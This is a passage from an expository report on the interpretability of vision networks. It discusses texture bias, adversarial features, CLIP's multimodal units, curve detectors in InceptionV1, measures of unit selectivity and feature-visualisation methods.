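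The link with boundaries also depends on how photographers use focus. They tend to focus on their subject and let the background blur, so the link would probably be weaker in a collection of pictures that were sharp throughout, even if the network's weights stayed the same. Differences in texture can also produce such contrasts, as when a hedge stands beside a plain wall. Entezari and Bair (2019) call similar units in another network "blur-contrast boundary" units, a name that attributes the contrast to blur. Researchers have found cells in the mouse visual cortex that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, and the Bernstein Network, a neuroscience association, quotes one of the researchers as saying that such signals are needed to separate an object from its background.

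### Texture and shape

An output unit for "elephant" could reliably identify elephants in ordinary photographs by responding to grey, wrinkled skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. When they redrew a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified it as an Indian elephant.

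The full test used 1,280 such images from 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and InceptionV1 31.2 per cent. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which meant that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, so the preference for texture can't be a fixed consequence of the architecture.

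Later work has cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer also carried over colours and pieces of outline, and that it spread the texture across the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture in the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did. The score therefore doesn't measure only how a network processes shape.

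Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when the researchers cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28 per cent with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes. People kept 98, 97 and 76 per cent on the same tests. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, although a modern training method raised the 6 × 6 figure to 62 per cent.

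That conclusion may be too strong. By the paper's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, but the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The networks were therefore tested with much more of the shape removed than of the texture. The shuffled pieces also have artificial edges. In addition, the two papers distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count an image filled with bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. The results of Burgert and colleagues for other kinds of images seem more secure. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

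*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the most recent re-examination, finds that even people often disagree about which texture a cue-conflict image contains. It also criticises the score, which gives the same ratio to a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures as to one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The paper's new test has 6,000 images in 20 categories, half recognisable by shape (such as hourglasses) and half by texture (such as brain coral). It scores how high the correct label ranks among all the network's labels. On this test the texture preference of an ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.49, or practically even, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Because the new test presents each cue in a pure form, it shows more about which cues a network can use than about which one would prevail in an ordinary photograph.

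The older ratio is still used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, uses it to measure the effect of training modelled on human visual development. But even a perfect score for shape wouldn't show that a network detects objects. An outline is a pattern in the pixels, just as a skin texture is, and a cardboard cut-out of an elephant has the same outline as the animal. Shape matters to whether a network detects objects only to the extent that outlines remain reliable signs of their objects in a wider range of scenes than textures do.

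### Patterns that people can't see

Some image-level causes have no ordinary name because nobody can see them. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can switch a network's answer from "dog" to "cat". Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace them to patterns that are highly predictive of the label in ordinary data, but that small changes to the image can remove or introduce. They call these patterns *non-robust features*.

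In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture until one network gave a chosen wrong answer, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong answers as labels. A person looking at the training set would see, for example, dogs labelled "cat". The new network still did well on ordinary photographs, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the non-robust features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

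*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that if the wrong labels are random, only the invisible patterns can predict them. If the labels depend on the original class, so that every dog is labeled a cat, the network could also learn to predict "cat" from the visible dog. The network learned the invisible patterns in this case too.

These patterns count as visual causes, because changing them alone changes the output. It is less clear what they correspond to in the world. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. Some are small patterns tied to visible ones, and therefore to the object in the picture. Others are artefacts of the dataset, independent of anything a person would recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features in general as noise-like and meaningless to people, which fits the second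 kind better. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern. It attributes these "adversarial bugs" to blind spots in one particular set of weights, so they would be causes in the image with no counterpart in the world.

Buckner asks whether people would use such patterns to classify things if they could see them. If so, it would be odd to dismiss the patterns as unreal merely because people can't see them. A pattern that comes from the way someone collected or compressed the photographs would be a poorer candidate for being real.

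Patterns that people cannot see also make units harder to name. The photographs that activate a unit most may all show dog heads, but part of the activation may come from something in them that nobody would notice. Chalupka and colleagues trained a program to make the smallest change to an image that would alter a given behaviour. In their bar example, it failed almost 40 per cent of the time at first and about 6 per cent after twenty rounds of experiments, when it had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones. The same search on a unit in a vision network would probably find an invisible change long before it found a visible one, such as removing a dog's snout.

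### One subject in photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit late in CLIP's image network that fires for photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, for drawings of the character, for spiders, and for pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 fires for photographs of faces but barely responds to drawings of them or to text. Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 units in CLIP's last convolutional layer to be interpretable and another 18 per cent to be polysemantic.

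A masked man and the letters of the word "spider" have no obvious visible pattern in common. Describing this unit by the patterns in its images would take a long list, whereas "Spider-Man" covers most of it. No single thing lies behind these patterns, since Spider-Man doesn't exist, a real spider isn't Spider-Man, and the word "spider" is neither. The unit therefore only resembles the case in which Roche and Sober's second theory favours the distant cause, where many rare patterns have a single thing behind them. People write related captions for these images, and that is what the images have in common. Goh and colleagues accordingly compare such units to the topics that language models learn from text.

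"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a unit that responds to Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand and found that more than 90 per cent of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit also fired, less strongly, for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. These weaker responses suggest that the unit detects a subject people write about rather than one man's face.

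Even a unit that responds to an abstract subject receives only pixels, and writing on an image changes those. When "iPod" was written eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent. CLIP also has a finance unit that, according to OpenAI, responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". OpenAI's researchers made this unit fire by adding dollar signs to an image of a dog, which caused CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank. If the unit represents piggy banks, its firing was an error. If it represents money as a subject, it fired correctly at the dollar signs, and the error came later, in the step from money to piggy banks.

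### Similarity classes or objects

Convolutional networks discard differences between images. Max pooling, for example, turns both 0, 7, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 7 into 7. Empiricist philosophers held that people form the general idea of a triangle by keeping what triangles have in common and leaving out the rest, but critics objected that they had never explained how people leave out the rest. In *Empiricism without magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that pooling units do this. He calls the whole process, repeated over many layers, "transformational abstraction", and thinks it is also a good model of how brains abstract. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on his later book, attributes to him the broader claim that suitably trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal cognitive faculties.

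Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of the networks but reaches the opposite conclusion about what they achieve. He adapts two arguments from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. The first is a regress:

1. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another.
2. All the network has to define each respect is resemblance to earlier images.
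3. Those images resembled one another in some respect too, which needs defining in the same way.
4. The process never ends, so the network never arrives at redness itself.

The second argument is that the approach is circular. A concept must have the same content each time someone uses it. If networks build contents out of similarities, things must be similar in some respect, and that respect must already have the same content each time. Lopes concludes that convolutional networks represent bundles of similar appearances and not objects. To represent objects, he argues, a system must also be able to express identity, number and negation. He proposes adding a second, language-like system and leaving judgements of similarity to the network.

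The regress seems weakest at its second step. A unit's weights depend on earlier images, but after training the network makes no further comparison with those images. Two images are alike for the unit if its fixed calculation gives both the same activation. This is a limited kind of identity, and it sorts images into exact classes, as the partitions of Chalupka and colleagues do, whereas resemblance alone would give overlapping groups.

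Lopes's conclusion about objects holds up better. A unit's activation is a single number, so high activations for two photographs don't show whether the photographs contain the same dog or two different dogs. Lopes borrows Quine's comparison of such incomplete objects to what mass nouns like "water" stand for. On this view, a "dog" unit could at most represent that there is some dog about, much as a person might say that there is some water on the floor. That is still a state of the world, though it doesn't pick out an individual animal, so the argument limits what a unit could represent in the world without ruling out that it represents something there.

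## Causality, generality and purity, tested on curve detectors

Curves raise fewer of these difficulties than dogs do. A curve is a pattern in the image, so a curve detector is right to fire for a drawn curve, and anyone can draw one to specification. Module 3b of InceptionV1 has ten units that fire for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors of ears or cars, which many doubt. The same team then spent months studying these ten units, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls curve detectors probably the best-characterised units in the network.

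### Three claims in one name

Someone who calls a unit a curve detector may be making as many as three claims. *Causality* is the claim that curves themselves make the unit fire, rather than something that usually accompanies them. *Generality* is the claim that the unit fires for all kinds of curves, whether thick or thin, dark or light, drawn in ink or formed by the rim of a plate. *Purity* is the claim that only curves make it fire. If a unit fires only for red curves and dogs' noses, causality holds for red curves, since adding one to an image makes the unit fire, but generality and purity do not hold.

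Generality and purity resemble two standard measures of a classifier:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{curves at which the unit fires}}{\text{all curves}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{curves at which the unit fires}}{\text{everything at which the unit fires}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 image patches contain a curve at the right orientation. A unit fires at 90 of them and at 99 (1 per cent) of the other 9,900. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 90/189, or 48 per cent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patches in a second collection contain such a curve, the same unit fires at 900 of them and at 90 of the rest. Its precision rises to 91 per cent because curves are more common, although the unit is exactly as pure as before.

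Recall is an imperfect guide to generality for a similar reason. If 95 of every 100 curves in a collection are dark lines on a light background, a unit that never fires for light lines can still have a recall of 95 per cent. Neither measure tests causality, because a detector of clock faces would score well on both if most of the curves in the collection belonged to clocks.

### Photographs that make unit 3b:379 fire

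The team did most of its photograph-based work on one unit, 3b:379, which fires in about 11 per cent of cases across ImageNet. Its sum before the ReLU averages about −200, and positive values become exponentially rarer as they increase.

The researchers sampled patches at every level of this scale, including the levels that the ReLU turns into zero. The highest activations came from clear curves at the unit's preferred orientation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise defective. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. One would expect this smooth decline from a curve detector, but the strongest images alone would not have revealed it.

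Many of the strongest images, however, showed clocks. A single activation doesn't indicate which part of a patch was responsible, so the team split the unit's sum into its terms:

$$z = b + \sum_{c,\,p} w_{c,p}\, a_{c,p}$$

Here a is the activation of channel c of module 3a at position p, w is the weight that connects it to 3b:379, and b is the bias. Each product is one earlier unit's contribution at one position. The split is slightly inexact because it ignores a ReLU inside the module. For each image, the researchers then drew the pattern that would most activate the contributing units, and the drawings showed the curves in the image. This is evidence for causality, though it depends on understanding the units in 3a.

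For a stricter test, one member of the team selected more than 800 images, with equal numbers from each band of activation. Without seeing the activations, he sorted the images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with clear curves at the top, which supports purity when the detector fires strongly.

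When the unit fired weakly, the result was less clear, because many of the images had been labelled "unrelated". When the team drew the contributions for these images, many of the drawings showed faint curves. The labeller had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages, and the team suggests that the unit is better than a person at spotting subtle curves. That may be right, but the drawings aren't independent evidence for it. They show what the units in 3a supposedly detect, so they would show a curve wherever an early curve detector fired, even if it fired by mistake.

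### Drawn curves and drawn angles

Photographs contain few clean curves and no record of their radius or orientation, so the team drew its own curves. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The drawings contain no clocks, plates or wheels, so this is strong evidence that curves themselves cause the unit to fire. Drawing the curves also let the team change one property at a time. Filling in the shape or changing its colour or brightness made little difference, and the unit responded to a wide range of radii, which supports generality.

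The curve detectors respond to roundness as well as orientation. This needed testing because they tolerate large radii and respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. They might therefore have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers tested this with angles, made of two straight arms meeting at a corner. The unit responded when either arm lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the shape of that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the strongest activation rose at every stage. This rules out one plausible alternative to "curve", but researchers can't test every other shape.

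The team also rotated photographs that excited one unit. As the image turned, that unit's activation fell away in a bell shape and the activation of the next unit in the family rose. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express this as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f(x) lists the activations of the ten units. Turning the image (g acting on x) has approximately the same effect as moving each activation along to the next unit in the list. Rotation doesn't change an object's identity or colours, so the test counts against any correlate that has no direction. It can't rule out a correlate that turns with the curve, such as shading along its inner side.

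Barely visible changes to the orientation or radius of the drawn curves sometimes moved the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only these two properties and expects that a search over all the pixels would find worse cases. So most curves at the right orientation make the unit fire, but some that look almost identical to a good example activate it much less.

The units are also a little more active when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the minute marks on a clock, and when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Nobody has established why the short lines help. Under this report's definition, the lines are part of the causal referent because adding them changes the activation, so "curve" is a good but slightly simplified name for what the units detect.

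The ten units leave gaps between their orientations, and Gorton found directions in 3b that fill some of them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose that the units and Gorton's directions are all slices of one continuous structure. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose basic element is a block of directions. One block of 16 directions stayed active while a drawn curve turned through a full circle. Its contribution m to the layer's activations returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so apart from a constant it is a sum of repeating components:

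$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

The components with ω = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The ω = 2 component has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down, so it captures orientation without direction. If this account is right, each of the ten units detects curves at its own orientation, but the network represents orientation across the whole block, and the division into ten units is somewhat arbitrary. The turning test used only curves, so it does not show whether other things activate the block.

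### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The units in 3b take most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in 3a. Each 3a channel connects to 3b:379 through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position the filter covers. For the 3a curve detector with the same orientation as 3b:379, the positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The 3a curve detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc. The weighted sum for 3b:379 is therefore high when a small piece of curve runs along the arc at each point.

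A simplified version shows how this separates curves from other shapes. Suppose each of five positions along the arc has a weight of 1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one, and the bias is −4. If the matching detector has an activation of 2 at all five positions, the sum is 10 − 4 = 6. If a line touches the arc at only two positions, the sum is 4 − 4 = 0, and the unit does not activate. An upside-down curve that activates only the opposite detector gives −10 − 4 = −14.

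In the real network, when two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the weights are larger on the side where they line up better. This pattern rotates from one member of the family to the next. The early curve detectors also respond weakly to upside-down curves. Those in 3b don't, which the negative weights from opposite orientations would explain. The early detectors depend on line detectors, which depend on simple edge filters. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a similar route from lines to curves in a transformer.

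Any set of test images leaves out some possible cause of firing, but every cause must act through the weights, so reading the weights gives evidence about purity as well as causality. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause. They also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and their combined effect could be significant. They conclude that any other stimulus that fires these units must be rare or have a weaker effect, which seems about as much as the evidence allows.

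To check their understanding of the algorithm, the researchers built curve detectors by hand, choosing the weights from that understanding instead of copying or training them. The detectors took hundreds of units in five layers, and according to Olah, a small Python program filled in the roughly 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial units with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in about the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

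The comparison shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce this behaviour, which supports causality and one part of generality. It can't establish purity, because the test images were all curves and would not have revealed a second, unexplained cause of the original units' responses. The artificial units also lacked the original units' tolerance of different colours and textures, so building arcs from smaller arcs explains the response to shape but not that tolerance.

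Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This use is evidence about the curve detectors' function, in Millikan's or Shea's sense, but only indirect evidence about what makes them fire.

### From curves to butterflies and buses

The categories become less clear in the next module, where unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with an odd second response at two other angles. Its dataset examples are cups and pans seen from above at a slant, and the team concluded that it detects tilted circles. The unit is impure as a curve detector but may be quite pure as a detector of tilted circles, so its purity depends on the description chosen.

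Higher-level units are harder to test because a dog's head can't be described with a few numbers, whereas a drawn curve needs only two. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from a 3D model, but they concede that such methods become laborious. By 2020 the team felt that it understood about 80 per cent of the early units in InceptionV1, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units.

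For units like these, researchers have relied more on statistics over labelled photographs, with conflicting results. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes had learned to detect the objects in them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) answered no to the question in their title, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?* They recorded thousands of units in AlexNet while it processed the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly, and applied several measures of selectivity to each unit.

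Zhou and colleagues had used precision among the 60 images that excite a unit most, and counted it as an object detector above 75 per cent. Another measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity, compares the average activation for a class A with the average for everything else:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\text{not } A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\text{not } A}}$$

Informedness is recall minus the proportion of other images that pass the same threshold, taken at the threshold where the difference is largest. Gale and colleagues also looked for units that respond more strongly to every member of a class than to any other image, and found none. Their main example is unit fc6.1199, which seems at first to detect Monarch butterflies:

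| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | 0.92 |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Precision at that threshold | below 0.01 |
| Recall when only the 60 strongest images count as firing | 0.05 |

The five numbers are consistent with each other. Of the 60 images with the strongest activations, 59 were Monarchs, but the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of those had an activation of exactly zero. The lower threshold included far more of the Monarchs, but over 99 per cent of the images that passed it were not Monarchs.

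Gale and colleagues call this last figure a false-alarm rate, which makes the unit sound worse than it is, because the term usually means the proportion of non-Monarchs that pass the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that proportion can't be more than 18 per cent. Precision is so low mainly because only one image in 581 is a Monarch. If 90 per cent of Monarchs and 8 per cent of other images passed a unit's threshold, its informedness would also be 0.82, but about 98 per cent of the images that passed would not be Monarchs. The curve example showed the same base-rate effect in a less extreme form.

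Rarity doesn't explain the low recall, however. A threshold that makes the unit precise excludes 95 per cent of the Monarchs, so the unit isn't a general Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and it might be a pure and general detector of that property. A bad score for class selectivity counts against one proposed name for a unit, but it doesn't rule out that the unit has a causal referent under another name.

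Mean selectivity has other faults. A unit that fires at only one image gets a perfect score of 1 for that image's class. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans are the largest group among the images that activate it most strongly.

InceptionV1 gave similar results. Network dissection, which matches a unit's active regions to labelled ones, had identified 25 units in module 4e as bus detectors because the overlap was at least 4 per cent of the combined area. The unit with the greatest overlap, 11 per cent, had no bus-class images among the 100 that activated it most strongly. The best of the 25 units had 58. That falls short of a bus detector but is far above chance, since buses made up only 0.3 per cent of the test images.

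Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers images optimised to excite each unit and asked whether the images shared a recognisable object, animal or place. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for about 4 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59 per cent of the output units. But the researchers told the volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a shape, colour or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have failed the test.

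Even the names of the measures vary. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a survey of methods for scoring descriptions of units, lists the measure of Zhou and colleagues under recall, whereas Gale and colleagues call it precision. Both labels make sense, depending on what is treated as the classifier. The proportion of images strongly activating a unit that show a lamp is precision if the unit is the classifier and is judged against the photographs' labels, but recall if the word "lamp" is the classifier and is judged against the unit's firing.

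The curve detectors might not do much better on such measures. When images are weighted by how common their activation levels are, most of those the team's labeller called curves activate 3b:379 weakly or not at all. The team chose not to publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors would have dominated it. The case for curves is stronger than the case for Monarchs mainly because experimenters could draw curves and read the weights.

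### How much weak firings matter

All these results depend on how much weight we give weak activations. A sceptic can object that a name based on strong activations describes only a tiny part of what the unit does, because strong activations are so rare. For 3b:379, they are too rare to be visible on a plot of how often each activation value occurs.

The team replied that a large activation has more influence on later layers than a small one, so each should count in proportion to its size. With p(a) for the probability of activation a, the share that belongs to curves is

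$$\frac{\sum_a a\, p(a)\, P(\text{curve} \mid a)}{\sum_a a\, p(a)}$$

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55 per cent of the unit's expected activation. The strongest firings can't account for all of that. If the positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the share that comes from activations above t is (1 + t/μ)e^(−t/μ). Firings above three times the mean then make up 5 per cent of all firings and supply only 20 per cent of the total activation, so curves must also account for many of the moderate firings. The team attributes the 45 per cent that curves don't supply to labelling errors and noise, which is still a lot to attribute to them.

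Ablation measures influence more directly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. Of the 50,000 images, the 100 that excited a unit most accounted for an average of 1.5 per cent of its total effect. That is more than seven times their share of the images, so strong firings do have extra influence, but they are too few to account for most of the effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 per cent, and for only 15 per cent in the first block of layers. If InceptionV1 is similar, the objection applies especially to early units such as curve detectors.

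The kinds of images that make a unit fire weakly matter more than the number of weak firings. A graded curve detector should respond weakly to flat curves, angles and curves at neighbouring orientations, and most of the sampled patches that weakly activate 3b:379 seem to be of these kinds. Unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, by contrast, fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Snow scenes still excite it strongly, but its weaker responses refute the claim that it detects only those scenes.

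Researchers still often judge units by their strongest images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows a unit's top images, with the active regions highlighted, to the language model GPT-5.4 and asks whether a single visual feature explains them all. The paper checks the answers with a prediction task on held-out examples. Even so, a judge given only the top images of unit 136 would probably classify it as responding only to winter sports, because those images don't include the dogs.

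## Feature visualisation as evidence about causes

A photograph that makes a unit fire also contains other things, so it doesn't show which of them caused the firing. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by starting with random noise and changing it step by step to make the chosen unit fire more strongly. Olah and colleagues list it first among their arguments that curve detectors detect curves. They argue that photographs from the dataset test how a unit behaves in practice, while an optimised image establishes a causal link. Whether an optimised image can establish that link depends on how the program makes it.

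### Climbing the gradient

Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation a, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. With x for the pixel values and η for the size of the step, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

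$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

A simple example is the unit with weights 1, 0 and −1, which detects a drop in brightness. While it is firing, its gradient is just its weights, so each step brightens the left pixel, darkens the right one and leaves the middle one unchanged. If brightness runs from 0 to 9, the starting noise is 6, 5 and 4, and η is 1, the activation starts at 2. After one step the pixels are 7, 5 and 3, and the activation is 4. After four steps the pixels are 9, 5 and 0, with the 5 left over from the noise, and the activation has reached its maximum of 9.

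In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search usually ends near a local maximum, an image that no small change would make activate the unit more strongly. A very different image might produce a stronger activation, and a search started from different noise might find it.

Researchers also have to choose what to maximise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximised the activation of a whole channel, but the target can also be a neuron at one position, a direction in activation space or the score for a class. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the final probability, because the easiest way to make "husky" more probable is often to make other classes less probable. The resulting image might then consist partly of evidence against other classes, such as "Eskimo dog".

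### What the constraints add

Without constraints, the search tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples and traces them partly to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Although the noisy patterns do cause the unit to fire, researchers suppress them because they want to know what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. Every method of suppressing them also changes the image in some other way.

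Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step. This removes noise but also real edges, so the picture for a unit that responds to fine lines may be smeared.

Random transformations shift, scale and rotate the image slightly before each step. In the 2017 work the shifts were up to 16 pixels, the scaling up to 5 per cent and the rotation up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect, while a curve or a snout keeps most of it. The finished image therefore favours patterns that tolerate small movements, and it may make a unit that needs exact alignment look more tolerant than it is.

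The frequency-based parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. With z for these strengths, w for a set of fixed multipliers that boost the coarse waves, and F⁻¹ for the operation that adds the waves up into an image,

$$x = F^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

In photographs, coarse waves carry far more energy than fine ones, and the multipliers build this imbalance into the search. They don't change which images are possible or which one scores highest, but the steepest route now goes through broad shapes before fine texture. Because the search stops long before the score stops improving, the route affects the result. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local maxima.

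A diversity term makes the program optimise several images together and rewards it for making them different. For each image a, the program computes a table G_a that records how strongly each pair of channels fires at the same positions. It then adds to the objective

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

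where vec(G_a) is the same table written out as one long list. The sum grows when two images have similar tables, so the minus sign turns resemblance into a penalty.

A diversity term, which pushes the optimised images in a set to differ from one another, changed the researchers' interpretation of unit 4a:143. A single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. But the researchers note that the term can also produce unrelated objects, such as eyes. An eye in one image may therefore be there because the unit responds to eyes, or only because the other images had none.

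### From 2009 to current methods

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2009 with hardly any constraints. In 2015, researchers added blurring, random shifts and penalties on pixel differences. In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched only among the outputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* combined the frequency-based parameterisation with random transformations, without a generator, and published optimised images for every channel of InceptionV1.

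The 2017 recipe works poorly on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Their method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, on which human recognition mainly depends. This halves the number of quantities to adjust and reduces the random changes to two, cropping and added noise. It also gives every image as much fine detail as an average photograph, whether or not the unit responds to that detail. MACO can't produce an image filled with a regular grid, for example, even for a unit that would respond best to one, because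 such an image has a few very strong waves.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that MACO's images still contain repeated patterns that are hard to interpret. Their method matches distributions of activations instead of maximising a unit's activation. It collects the photograph patches that excite the unit most, records how activations in earlier layers are distributed for those patches, and adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. Matching alone could put grass into the image for a beak detector, because birds often stand on grass, so the method weights each earlier activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit.

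Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures by removing noise in stages. They don't look for one best image. With p(x) for the probability of an image among natural ones and s(x) for the activation it produces, they draw images with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

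where β sets how strongly to favour high activations and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. They applied the method to directions found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder in DINOv3, a recent vision model.

Older versions of feature visualisation also remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) optimises images for sparse-autoencoder directions using pixel penalties and random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction. Feature accentuation, a related technique, starts the search from a photograph instead of noise.

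### The causal-link argument

Olah and colleagues reason that everything in an optimised image "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". *Feature Visualization* had already claimed that optimisation separates causes from things that merely correlate with them. Written out for unit 4b:409, the argument has six steps:

1. The search starts from noise, which contains no snouts, heads or lawns.
2. Each step changes the image only in ways that raise the unit's activation.
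3. So any structure in the finished image is there because it raised the activation.
4. A lawn that merely accompanies dogs in photographs doesn't raise the activation, so the search doesn't add one.
5. The finished image contains a dog's head.
6. So dogs' heads cause the unit to fire.

If the search has no constraints, the first four steps are nearly right, except for leftover noise such as the middle pixel in the example. MACO and VITAL both deal with this noise by fading out the areas that the search hardly changed.

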